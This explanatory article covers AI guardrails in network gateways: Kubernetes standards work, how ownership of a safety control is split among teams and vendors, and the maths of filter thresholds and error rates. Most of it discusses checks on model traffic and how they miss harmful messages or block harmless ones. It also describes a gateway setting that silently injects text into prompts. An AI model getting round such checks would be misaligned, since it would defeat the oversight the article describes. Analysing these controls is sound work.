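# Who owns AI safety controls in shared network infrastructure

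## How AI guardrails came to run in network gateways

An AI guardrail is a check, outside a model's own weights, that allows, blocks, flags or rewrites a prompt or a response. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a guardrail leaves them alone. It can be as simple as a pattern that matches card numbers, or it can be a second, smaller model that scores text for threats or attempted manipulation. At first it was mainly the labs, the companies that train AI models, that ran such checks, and they did so on their own servers. Many organisations now run guardrails themselves in an AI gateway, a proxy between applications and AI models that routes requests and applies policy to their content. (A proxy is a program that receives messages meant for another machine and passes them on.)

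Guardrails can also run in a service mesh, a layer of proxies that carries and controls traffic between an organisation's own services. A shop's stock, billing and delivery programs might exchange data through a mesh and reach an outside AI model through a gateway. In practice the two overlap, since a mesh proxy can also serve as the exit to the internet.

An organisation's platform team and its application teams share this equipment. The platform team runs the shared infrastructure, and each application team builds and runs one product or service on it. Kubernetes, the open-source system that many organisations use to run software across a cluster of machines, builds this split into Gateway API, its standard for configuring network traffic. A design proposal from Gardener, a project for managing such clusters, summarises the roles: the platform administrator provisions the gateway, and application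 teams own the routes, which attach to the gateway and specify which requests go where.

### Where a control can sit

A safety control can act at five points between a user and a model, and it misses different things at each. In the table, a lab's API is the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to the lab's models. A cloud's model service offers models from several labs under one cloud account.

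| Place | What a control there can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The full text of the current request, including instructions the application added | Who is asking, and all other requests, unless the text includes them |
| The lab's API | Requests to that lab's models from all its customers | Traffic to other labs; the end user, unless the application passes on an identifier |
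| A cloud's model service | One customer's requests to every model the service offers | Requests the customer sends elsewhere |
| The application | The logged-in user, the purpose of the product, what happens to the answer | Other applications' requests |
| The gateway | Prompts and responses of every application that routes through it, whichever supplier answers | What the application knows but does not send; traffic that goes around the gateway |

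Controls in the weights are safety controls but not guardrails, and they differ in kind from the other four. A lab trains the model to refuse certain requests, those refusals are part of every copy of the weights, and nobody can adjust them without further training.

More of an organisation's AI traffic can be checked at the gateway than anywhere else inside the organisation, but the gateway has little context for judging it. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is routine in a pharmacist's tool and may be a warning sign in a homework helper. The gateway can identify which service sent the question, but whoever writes the rule still has to know what that service is for. The gateway can also check only the traffic that the network routes through it. In Gateway API's *GEP-4894*, a proposal for describing destinations such as a lab's API, a platform engineer wants all outside calls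 to pass through specific gateways. The sample rules allow only the gateway to reach the internet from its namespace, a partition of the cluster. Without such rules, an application team with its own access key can call a lab directly.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks its support chatbot about a late refund and pastes in a card number. Foster, in *The Illustrated Primer to GenAI Networking*, arranged the features of current gateways into a single sequence, and the customer's message would pass through it roughly like this:

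1. The gateway authenticates the chatbot: it confirms which service is calling and whether that service may use AI models at all.
2. An input guardrail reads the prompt. It can reject the message, reply with a stock sentence, or strip out the card number and let the rest through.
3. The gateway settles which model will answer. The chatbot may have named one, or the gateway may choose one from the content of the question.
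4. The gateway searches a cache for an earlier question with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, it returns the stored answer and no model runs.
5. It counts tokens, the fragments of words by which models read text and suppliers bill for it, against the chatbot's budget.
6. It picks a server, translates the request into that supplier's format and attaches the supplier's access key. The chatbot never needs to hold the key.
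7. The model answers. It may belong to a lab on the other side of the internet, or the shop may host it.
8. An output guardrail reads the answer for personal data, abusive language and leaked secrets.
9. The gateway counts the output tokens, saves the answer to the cache and records the exchange in its logs.

The sequence is a composite. Foster compared four products (LiteLLM, Portkey, Kong and Envoy) and found that each ships some combination of these features. The input check comes early because it takes much less compute than running a model. The order also affects correctness because one step can change the text that another relies on.

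NGINX's *Secure LLM traffic with F5 AI Guardrails* describes a gateway built on NGINX, a widely used web server and proxy. In the worked example, a user sends a US social security number. The gateway blocks the request before it reaches the model and returns a 403 error to the application with the message "Request blocked by guardrails policy." When the model's answer contains such a number, the gateway withholds the answer and returns a similar error. The gateway sends the text to a separate guardrail service for inspection, and what that service blocks depends entirely on which detectors someone has switched on there, through a different dashboard. So even a simple installation has one control configured in two places. The gateway's configuration determines which traffic is inspected, and the guardrail service's configuration determines what counts as a violation.

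### Why the gateway reads the body

Older gateways needed to read only the headers of a web request, which are short labelled lines, and not the body, which holds the content. In Foster's example of a traditional request, a program asks for the balance of user 42, and the headers give the destination, the caller's authorisation and the data format. A request to an AI model has similar headers, but the name of the model, the user's words and settings such as temperature (how random the output should be) are all in the body. A gateway that read only the headers could not distinguish an expensive model from a cheap one, or an ordinary question from an attack. Foster likens reading the body to deep packet inspection, in which network equipment reads the contents of traffic as well as its address labels.

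Some network engineers dislike making proxies read the body of a request. When Utt (2025), in *"AI Gateway" Working Group Proposal*, asked the Kubernetes networking community for comments, Sandor Szuecs's only request was to get rid of routing based on the body. Szuecs suggested that AI software put the routing information in a header so that proxies could run efficiently, and Utt agreed that body-based routing had frustrated many people. A header would solve the routing problem but do little for guardrails, which have to check the text itself. One small effect is that NGINX's product stops asking the model server for compressed responses once guardrails are on, because the filter needs plain text.

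Once a gateway opens a request's body to find the model's name, adding a safety check takes little extra work. At least one component that engineers first built to direct traffic gained content checks this way. *llm-d-inference-payload-processor* (Guy and Rozenbaum) describes Kubernetes software originally named Body Based Routing, which grew into a general framework for processing requests and responses. llm-d's *Inference Payload Processor (IPP)* now lists guardrails and content filtering among the software's common uses, along with reading the model's name.

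### Reasons for the move

The best-documented reason is that organisations buy from several model suppliers at once. Replying to Utt, Dan Sun said this traffic is distinctive because it is billed by token, uses a different interface for each provider, and needs to fall back from one model to another. Sun wanted central management to "monitor, secure and control the cost" of it. Evan Jones wrote that self-hosted models made up only a small fraction of the workloads at Jones's organisation, which had clearer needs at the network layer, including security and monitoring. Each lab's filters cover its own models and follow its own categories. A company that wants one rule on customer data across three suppliers has to apply it at a point that traffic to all three passes through, or write it separately into every application.

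The need to control costs and audit use also favors gateways, though much of the evidence here comes from sellers. On 5 August 2026 the network company Cloudflare launched a gateway that attaches a verified identity to each AI request. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Identity-Aware AI Gateway to track who is using AI* (2026), Cloudflare's technology chief made the sales argument that fear of surprise bills and accidental leaks was pushing companies to lock down access to AI. More usefully, Max Baumgarten, a security engineer at the freight company Flexport, said that shared access keys make it "almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service." Flexport is a Cloudflare customer, so his testimony is friendly, but the problem is easy to verify because the supplier's bill has only one line when ten teams share a key. Databricks' *AI governance with Unity Gateway*, the manual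 for a data platform's gateway, documents features for cost control and auditing, including hard spending caps and logs of requests and responses.

InfoQ's *An Evolutionary Architecture Pattern for Managing AI's Pace of Change* uses these points to make a general case for putting guardrails, routing and audit into one control plane, the layer from which operators configure everything else, to prevent costly incidents. Manuals can show that a feature exists, and engineers can report what they want from it, but neither kind of evidence measures how many harmful outputs a gateway stops, or whether it stops more than the same check would inside the application.

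Open-weight models supply another reason, though it rests more on inference than on what people have reported. When an organisation runs a downloaded model on its own machines, its requests no longer pass through the lab's API or the filters there. The refusals trained into the weights remain. Some developers also publish a separate filter model, but whoever runs the main model has to install it. The organisation must therefore add its own guardrail or do without one. NGINX's guide covers this arrangement, with the guardrail in front of a model inside the cluster. However, nobody who answered Utt gave missing lab filters as a reason for standardising AI gateways. They wrote about cost, security, monitoring and the variety of suppliers.

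Guardrails have only partly moved to gateways. Labs still train their models to refuse, and large labs still screen traffic on their own APIs. A prompt that passes the shop's gateway then goes through the lab's checks, and a customer who sees a refusal may not be able to tell whether it came from the gateway or the lab.

### The Kubernetes working group

Most of the public design work on these gateways has gone through Kubernetes. Utt proposed an "AI Gateway" working group on 12 June 2025. Rob Scott worried that it would spread the networking community too thin, since an existing project already dealt with routing to self-hosted models. Antonio Ojea objected that Kubernetes working groups exist to coordinate several interest groups on a time-limited problem, and he thought this seemed like a job for a single interest group. Utt rewrote the proposal to stress that the group would only produce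 proposals, the steering committee reviewed it, and the group started on 25 September. It met four days later without an agreed name for its central idea (AI Gateway Working Group, 2025). The meeting notes list "Full Request Processing?" and "Body-Based Processing?" as possible names, then record that the entire contents of a message matter. One member gave prompt guards as an example of a building block that should work the same way for live requests and overnight batches.

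Kubernetes' *WG AI Gateway Charter* gives the working group the task of finding out whether the features of existing AI gateways have "staying power" and deserve a standard. Prompt guards come first in its list of seven example features. The charter describes them as content safety rules that "detect and block sensitive or malicious prompts", and a companion item, "Response Risk", covers the model's answers. The group does not promise to act on every item and will not build its own gateway. The charter does not specify who in an organisation should write the content safety rules.

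In March 2026, Kubernetes' *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* presented the group's two main proposals. The payload-processing proposal would give operators a standard way to declare which processors inspect a message, in what order, and what happens when one fails. Its listed uses begin with malicious prompts and response filtering, followed by routing and caching. The egress proposal covers access keys, regional restrictions, and switching suppliers when one fails, for traffic that leaves the cluster for outside AI services. The announcement also describes intended users, including platform operators who provide managed access to AI services, developers who need a backup supplier, and compliance engineers who enforce regional limits, but none of these user stories is about harmful content.

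### Where the proposals stand

By late summer 2026, the egress work had advanced in parts. Its backers had closed the first full version, proposal 4747, and split it up because of disputes about encryption settings and gateways that strangers could misuse. The first of the smaller proposals, Gateway API's *GEP-5093*, lets an operator request an address inside the cluster for a gateway, because a gateway that attaches a company's access key to whatever it receives should not be open to the internet. Kubernetes' *Gateway API v1.6* (2026), released on 30 June, added a way to name an outside AI service as a destination, with a warning not to assume that the feature is ready for production. Both features are experimental. Under the rules in Gateway API's *Gateway Enhancement Proposal (GEP)*, maintainers may change or remove an experimental feature, and they reject one that fails to meet its criteria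 within a set period, by default six months.

Payload processing, the part that would standardise guardrails, is further behind, but vendors already offer their own versions. NGINX ships a "PayloadProcessor" inspired by the group's draft and tells customers to treat it as experimental because the draft may change. Databricks calls its equivalent "service policies", and the open-source gateway kgateway has a setting named "AIPromptGuard". An organisation that changes gateways therefore has to rewrite its safety rules in another format. The kgateway documentation also describes a setting that adds text to every prompt on a route, using the example "Answer all questions in French." Anyone with permission to edit that setting can change how a chatbot behaves without touching its code.

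## What it means to own a safety control

Permission to edit a gateway's settings is one of several things people mean when they say that a team owns a safety control. They may also mean that the team decides what the control should block, keeps it running, or takes the blame when it misses something. In a small company one person may do all of this. In shared infrastructure the work and the duties often belong to different people, so it helps to separate six parts of ownership:

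- Authority is the right, under an organisation's own rules, to decide what the control blocks and how strictly.
- Technical ability is the access needed to change how the control behaves, such as permission to edit the gateway's configuration or the means to retrain a classifier.
- Operation is the daily work of keeping the control running, installing updates and responding to alarms.
- Knowledge of effects means knowing what the control catches, what it misses and whom it blocks by mistake.
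- Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.
- Liability is exposure, under law or contract, to paying compensation or a penalty.

Accountability is the hardest of these to define because many writers use the word loosely. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, separate two senses. As a virtue, accountability means being open and responsive. As a mechanism, it is an arrangement in which an actor gives an account to a forum, which considers the account and may impose consequences. For instance, a developer might describe a system to a regulator, which might then order a redesign. Inside a company, the forum could be a manager, an audit committee or the board. The mechanism is the useful sense here because it requires a named actor and a named forum.

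Transparency makes information available without making anyone responsible for judging it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models, calls transparency without accountability "publication without consequence". An example would be a dashboard of blocked messages that every employee can open but nobody has to act on. Liability can also exist without accountability. A contract might make a supplier pay a fixed sum for each outage without anyone having to explain what went wrong. Conversely, an engineer may have to justify a setting to a manager without facing any legal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing narrowly on who must pay overlooks much of what makes responsibility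 useful.

### A bank's self-harm filter

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot. The chatbot uses an AI lab's model, which the bank rents through a cloud provider's model service. Every message first goes through a gateway that the bank's platform team runs. The gateway's vendor also supplies a self-harm filter, a classifier that gives each message a score between 0 and 1. When a score exceeds the threshold, the gateway stops the message and replies with a helpline number. Bank policy gives the application team the right to set the chatbot's safety requirements, but only the platform team can edit the gateway.

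One evening, a customer who has fallen behind on a mortgage writes that the family would be better off with the life insurance money. The message contains none of the usual words, the score is low, and the chatbot explains how to make a claim. Another customer asks how to close the account of a brother who died by suicide. The gateway stops that message and sends the helpline number. The filter has made one error of each kind, and the six parts of its ownership are scattered:

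| | Lab | Cloud | Gateway vendor | Platform team | Application team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None over the filter | None over the filter | Decides what the classifier counts as self-harm | Decides which filters the shared gateway offers | Decides, on paper, what the chatbot must block |
| Technical ability | Can retrain the model but not the filter | Can change or withdraw the model service | Can retrain the classifier | Can move the threshold or switch the filter off | Can only file a request |
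| Operation | None | Runs the model's servers | Ships updates | Runs the filter and responds to alarms | Runs the chatbot |
| Knowledge of effects | None: stopped messages never reach the model | None, for the same reason | Test results on general text | Counts of stopped messages | Complaints, and what customers were trying to do |
| Accountability | For the model's own behaviour | For the model service | To the bank, for the classifier | To the bank's managers, for the gateway | To the bank's managers, for the chatbot |
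| Liability | Depends on contract and law | Depends on contract and law | Depends on contract and law | Normally the bank's, not the team's | Normally the bank's, not the team's |

The entries follow from the invented facts and would change with a different contract or set of permissions, but nobody in this table has the authority, technical ability and knowledge together. The application team hears from the bereaved customer and has the right to demand a change, but it cannot make one. The platform team could move the threshold in a minute, but it knows only how many messages were stopped. Moving the threshold would not fix both errors, because a lower one would catch more veiled messages but also stop more innocent ones, and a higher one would do the reverse. Only the vendor can retrain the classifier to do better on both, but it may not know that either conversation took place.

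The usual categories for AI accountability fit this arrangement badly. A review by Chaturvedi and colleagues describes four groups of actors: providers, who supply the model; integrators, who build prompts, tools and interfaces around it; deployers, who set policy and run the system; and overseers, who include internal reviewers and regulators. A more detailed table in the review assigns guardrails to the "application developer" and has no row for a cloud, a gateway vendor or a platform team. The review also treats the choice of a detection threshold as an accountability decision, to be recorded with its justification, and assigns it to the same application layer. At the bank, this would make the application team accountable for a threshold it cannot change. Counting the platform team as part of the "deploying organisation", to which the review assigns policy, roles and override authority,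 would not distinguish it from the application team, which belongs to the same organisation.

### What the lab keeps

The lab doesn't run the bank's filter, but its own controls still shape the chatbot's answers. How many of those controls it keeps depends on how it sells the model. A lab that sells access directly keeps nearly all of them, because every request goes through its own API. These providers regularly update their models, as Cobbe and colleagues note, and a customer may lack both the visibility and the capacity to reassess each new version. The customer typically accepts a standard contract and has no access to the provider's systems.

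Selling a model through a cloud provider divides this control. The trained-in refusals come with the model, and the lab still decides what goes into the next version. The lab's filters and misuse monitoring are less certain to apply. When the provider runs the model on its own servers, the lab can screen the bank's messages only if it has arranged this with the provider.

Outsiders can rarely check such arrangements. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to chart relationships among about 9,700 organisations in the AI industry, but they caution that public documents omit private deals. A bank can learn from a press release that a lab supplies a cloud provider, but it probably has to ask which company screens its customers' messages.

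### The problem of many hands

Political theorists described the difficulty in the bank's table long before AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it "the problem of many hands". It is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions because so many officials contribute to them in so many ways. The usual responses were to assign responsibility by hierarchy, to the officials in charge, or to treat it as collective. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility and argued for judging each person by causal and volitional criteria.

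Thompson (2017) later explained in *Designing Responsibility* how these criteria work in large organisations. Under the causal test, a person is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without that person's act or omission. Thompson adjusts the test to rule out the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because if everyone used it, nobody would be responsible. Under the volitional test, people are responsible insofar as they could have acted otherwise. Ignorance can excuse them unless it was deliberate or negligent. Executives cannot use their failure to foresee a particular mistake as an excuse if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

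The tests work quite well on the missed message. Suppose the vendor trained the classifier mostly on explicit statements, the platform team kept the default threshold, and the application team launched the chatbot without trying any messages about debt. Each team's action was plausibly a cause. Being unable to edit the gateway does not excuse the application team, because it could have run a test or delayed the launch. Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. Dozens of people contributed to "a customer came to harm", but only a few could have ensured that somebody tested the filter on the kinds of messages a bank's customers write.

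However, Thompson concedes that an organisation can do more harm than its members did separately, and that the fault often lies in how it is set up. The people who know about a defect may not be the ones with the power to fix it. Thompson proposes appointing specific people in advance to monitor the structure and make or recommend changes. They should be independent and well informed, but these requirements conflict because people learn most about an organisation by being close to it. A bank could apply the idea by making one person accountable for the whole path of a customer's message. Thompson admits that such appointments add more people, though with more precisely defined duties.

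Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computing in the 1990s. According to Cobbe and colleagues, she pointed out that groups usually build computer systems from components made by others, and that software vendors demanded property protection for their products while denying as much accountability for them as they could. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits that work for machine learning and argues that any scheme must settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Asking which team owns a guardrail settles at most the first of these questions.

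### The accountability horizon

The problem of many hands can arise within a single organisation. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI services have made it worse by spreading the contributors across a supply chain. A company that once built other people's components into its own product now connects to services that the suppliers still control. Typically, no single actor controls the whole chain.

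Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn, but may know nothing beyond that. This makes risks hard to assess, because judging whether a system is safe for a given purpose requires understanding both how it was built and how people will use it. The supplier doesn't know how the system will be used, and the customer doesn't know how it was built. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor knows enough about both, or has enough control over both. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how far along the chain particular companies can see.

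*Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Each organisation in a chain can add its own instructions but can see only what it added. The same can happen between two teams in one company. If the platform team makes a change through kgateway's prompt setting, the application team could search its own code for the cause.

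Gaps in knowledge should be easier to close between teams in one company than between companies. A bank's managers can order the platform team to share its logs with the application team, but they cannot order a lab to disclose how it trained a model. So ignorance between teams is a weaker excuse than ignorance between companies. It is still common enough that *No One to Blame* (2026), which classifies the conditions that defeat accountability for AI, lists both kinds. Organisations can spread responsibility across their own roles and teams, or across other organisations through supply chains and outsourcing, until no single actor is answerable.

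The research covers companies better than teams. Cen and colleagues treat each organisation as one unit, so the whole bank would be a single point on their map. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), without good records along the chain, it is difficult to find the point of failure or the party with the power to fix it, and each participant can plausibly blame another. This applies to teams as well as companies.

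### How engineers see their part

The best evidence on how people inside these chains think comes from *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), which draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers and related staff in industry, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they usually thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, nearly always at another point in the chain. A developer who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another, who had to fill in a privacy questionnaire, found that engineers on the team did not know how the company secured its storage, because that "depends on IT support and configuration."

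Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also makes it acceptable not to ask what happens outside one's own part. The engineers did think about harm when their reputations were at stake, or when friends asked whether their work helped drones kill people. But one of them said that no one "from the top" had asked for work on responsible AI.

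A guardrail in a gateway is a module of this kind, and it appeals partly because application developers don't need to know how it works. If the pattern holds, an application team will assume that the platform team has dealt with self-harm, and the platform team will assume that each application team has checked whether the shared filter suits its product. This is an extrapolation. Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts, and the roles they list, which range from machine-learning engineers to system integrators and project managers, don't include platform engineers. The interviews also predate the gateways described here.

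### Duties without control

A company can remain responsible for a task after losing the means to fulfil that responsibility. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off lie. Companies can move the first without moving the second. The paper is about AI agents that pass work between companies, but the distinction also applies to a gateway. A bank can send its messages through a vendor's classifier and still have to answer for what happens to its customers.

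In their theory, whether responsibility moves with the work depends on how much effort it takes to check an output and how far a contract or professional rule can transfer responsibility for it. Reading an account number off a form is easy to check and easy to hand over. When checking is hard or responsibility is difficult to transfer, they predict that the organisation that must answer for the output will keep control of evidence, review and sign-off. A self-harm filter seems to be such a case, since the bank cannot easily tell which of a million passed messages the filter should have stopped.

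They also coin the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when decision rules move out of governed systems and into informal instructions to an AI agent. Such rules have no formal owner, version history, test record or monitoring for drift. The customer organisation remains responsible for the decisions but has lost the controls it used to govern them. A gateway could reduce some of this debt, because teams can keep its configuration in a system that records every change, including who made it and when. The record will not show whether a new threshold was right for the bank's customers unless somebody also tested it. They illustrate their theory and offer testable propositions, but do not test it.

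*Who Can Say No?* (2026), which is about control over the most advanced AI, argues that information must also arrive soon enough for someone to change course. If a system changes faster than the people in charge can understand and challenge it, "formal authority may remain while practical control disappears." On a much smaller scale, an application team that reviews its safety settings every quarter has little practical control over a classifier that the vendor updates every week.

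### Should responsibility follow control?

A natural view is that whoever controls a safety measure should answer for it, since it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could have changed. This principle is close to Thompson's volitional test, and few would dispute it, but it should not let people escape responsibility by making themselves unable to act. If an application team gave up its editing rights to save work, lacking those rights is a poor excuse for not making a change.

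The argument is also practical, since penalties improve a filter only if they influence someone who can change it. Cobbe and colleagues warn that holding the wrong actors accountable can defeat the purpose of accountability. But the influence can be indirect. A bank that pays for a vendor's mistake can demand a better classifier or find another vendor. This depends on the customer's bargaining power, so it works badly for a small firm that relies on one of the few large cloud companies and had to accept a standard contract.

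The assumption that each control has one controller is more doubtful. The bank's vendor controls what the classifier has learned, the platform team controls the threshold, and the application team controls what the chatbot does with messages that pass. Each could be responsible for its own decisions, but someone also has to answer for how those decisions combine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar division for supply chains, allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It also notes that some risks arise from the way separate technologies interact and do not appear until somebody uses them together. If the vendor tested its classifier at a threshold of 0.5 and the platform team chose 0.8 to stop false alarms in an unrelated product, each could defend its own decision, and the chatbot could still miss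 the customer with the mortgage.

The people who control a safety setting may not know what it does, either. The platform team can change the threshold but does not read the complaints. On Thompson's account, ignorance does not excuse the team if it should have expected trouble and could have asked. The better remedy is to give one team both the knowledge and the control, by sending complaints to the platform team or by letting the application team control its own settings. But platform engineers who serve fifty products cannot study each product's customers, and if fifty teams choose their own settings, the bank will lose much of the consistency it bought the gateway for.

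Responsibility does not always move with control. Under European data protection law, for example, a company cannot shed its duties by hiring someone else to do the work. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation that decides how personal data is used keeps its obligations when it uses another company's platform. The court looks at an organisation's actual influence rather than its label in the contract, and does not usually hold it responsible for stages it does not influence. These rulings concern personal data and do not settle who is responsible for a guardrail, but they show that a legal system can leave a duty with one organisation while another does the work.

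A narrower principle holds despite these objections. The bank answers to its customers for the chatbot, whoever runs the filter. Each other party answers to the bank for the decisions it controls, so the vendor is responsible for the classifier and the platform team for the threshold. Because the bank remains responsible to its customers, it needs matching rights, including the right to see the vendor's test results, to be told about updates and to reverse them. Without those rights, the bank has to rely on other people's goodwill to keep its promises to customers.

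### Risk ownership inside the labs

Labs also have to decide internally who owns a risk, and their published rules seldom name anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with clear but unpublished internal ownership would score badly. The policies deal with dangers such as biological weapons and do not cover the everyday filters in a bank's gateway.

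Of the twelve companies assessed, only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. It delegated authority to named classes of senior executive and scored 75% on risk ownership. NVIDIA and Anthropic scored 50%, and the other nine scored 25% or less. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer who approved decisions to train or deploy models, but the assessors could not tell whether this officer owned the risks or advised the people who did. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which would check whether owners had done their work.

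The same policies did much better on procedure. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model.

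## Who chooses the blocking threshold

Someone has to choose the blocking threshold for the self-harm filter in the bank's gateway. That choice sets the balance between harmful messages the filter misses and harmless ones it blocks.

### From a score to a decision

The bank's gateway blocks any message whose score exceeds the threshold. Some products report a few severity levels instead of a continuous score, and the operator picks the lowest level to block. Either way, a higher threshold makes the filter more lenient.

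Four quantities describe the result:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. A filter that catches 90% of harmful requests has a false negative rate of 10%.
- The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful.
- Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were harmful.

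A filter's catch rate means little without its false positive rate, because a filter that blocked everything would catch all harmful content. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) advertises filters that block "up to 88%" of harmful content, but a buyer also needs to know how much harmless content they block.

Precision is the easiest of the four to misjudge, since it depends on the users as well as the filter. Take a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and give it a million requests from each of two applications:

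| | 0.1% of requests harmful | 5% of requests harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 45,000 |
| Harmless requests | 999,000 | 950,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 9,500 |
| All blocks | 10,890 | 54,500 |
| Precision | 8% | 83% |

Both columns use the same classifier and threshold. An engineer reviewing the first application's blocked messages would find that eleven in twelve were harmless and might conclude that the filter was broken, while a colleague on the second application would be fairly satisfied with it.

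Precision is p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR), where p is the base rate, TPR is the share of harmful requests caught and FPR is the false positive rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, uses this formula to compare a single detector with an ensemble. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the single detector's precision would be 57% and the ensemble's 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The study advises operators to derive thresholds from their own base rate.

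At low base rates, small changes in the false positive rate have large effects on precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 0.1% of harmless interactions. When one interaction in a thousand is an attack, its precision is 47.4%, compared with 8% for the filter in the table, which blocks ten times as many harmless requests. Operators rarely know the base rate exactly, so the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. It also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, such as a large transfer, where attacks make up more of the traffic.

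### The cost of a threshold

Precision doesn't settle where the threshold should go, because a missed threat and a wrongful block rarely cost the same. The expected cost per request at a threshold t is:

p × c_miss × FNR(t) + (1 − p) × c_block × FPR(t)

Here p is again the base rate, c_miss is the average cost of letting a harmful request through, and c_block is the average cost of blocking a harmless one, such as a lost sale or a helpline number sent to a bereaved brother. FNR(t) and FPR(t) are the false negative and false positive rates at threshold t. The share of all traffic that is harmful and gets through is p × FNR(t), and the share that is harmless and gets blocked is (1 − p) × FPR(t). The best threshold has the lowest total cost. The costs don't have to be in money, since only their ratio affects which threshold is best.

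Without a filter, the cost is p × c_miss, so a filter is worth having only if it brings the total cost below that. In the application where 0.1% of requests are harmful, the filter wrongly blocks about eleven harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so it is worth having only if the cost of a miss is more than eleven times that of a wrongful block. Where 5% are harmful, it is worth having even if the cost of a miss is only a quarter of that of a wrongful block.

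If the score s is an accurate probability of harm, the best threshold is c_block / (c_block + c_miss). At that score, the expected loss from blocking a message, (1 − s) × c_block, equals the expected loss from passing it, s × c_miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful block, the gateway should block anything above 1/11, or about 0.09.

Raw scores are seldom accurate probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident. Adjusting each model's scores by a single number, fitted on labelled examples, cut the error in its stated confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But half of the test items were harmful, so scores adjusted on such a sample would still overstate the danger in traffic where harm is rare. An operator would have to correct them again for the share of harmful content in its own traffic.

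Hu also used a near-identical formula for weighing errors to compare moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. No model did best in every setting. When 5% of items are harmful, Hu's error rates favor OLMo over the larger Qwen2.5-32B if both errors count equally, but favor Qwen if a miss counts ten times as much as a false flag. The test covered only single messages in English and compared models rather than thresholds, but choosing between a cautious model and a lenient one involves the same trade-off as choosing a threshold.

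### One setting for two applications

Suppose a gateway serves an internal coding assistant and a public chatbot, each of which receives a million requests. The gateway's filter has two settings. The strict one catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, while the lenient one catches 70% and wrongly blocks 0.1%. In both applications, missing a harmful request does ten times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. The table gives the total harm, counting one wrongful block as 1.

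| | Coding assistant (0.1% harmful) | Public chatbot (5% harmful) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 500,000 | 510,000 |
| Lenient for both | 3,999 | 150,950 | 154,949 |
| Strict for both | 10,990 | 59,500 | 70,490 |
| Lenient for the assistant, strict for the chatbot | 3,999 | 59,500 | 63,499 |

A platform team that had to pick one setting for the whole gateway would sensibly pick the strict one, because it has the lower total. The coding assistant would then be worse off than with no filter at all, and nobody looking only at gateway-wide figures would notice.

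How much harm a filtering error does depends on the product. Failing to block the same harmful text is worse in a children's homework helper than in a tool for adult novelists. In a tool that helps staff review reports of abuse, nearly every legitimate request quotes something abusive, so a strict filter would block the work the tool is meant to support.

### How error rates change with the traffic

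The example assumed that the filter has the same error rates in both applications. Recent measurements suggest that this assumption makes the single threshold look better than it is, because a threshold tuned on one kind of text can have quite different error rates on another.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) used 200 curated examples to set a detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, it wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four models it was attached to. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real-user prompts produced fewer false positives, so the small sample size did not explain the increase. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set a threshold in each of 20 subject domains and applied it to each of the others. The false positive rate, nominally 5%, was 7% in the median case and 26–31% at the 95th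 percentile. The detector still ranked harmful items above harmless ones nearly as well as before, so the problem was mostly the threshold.

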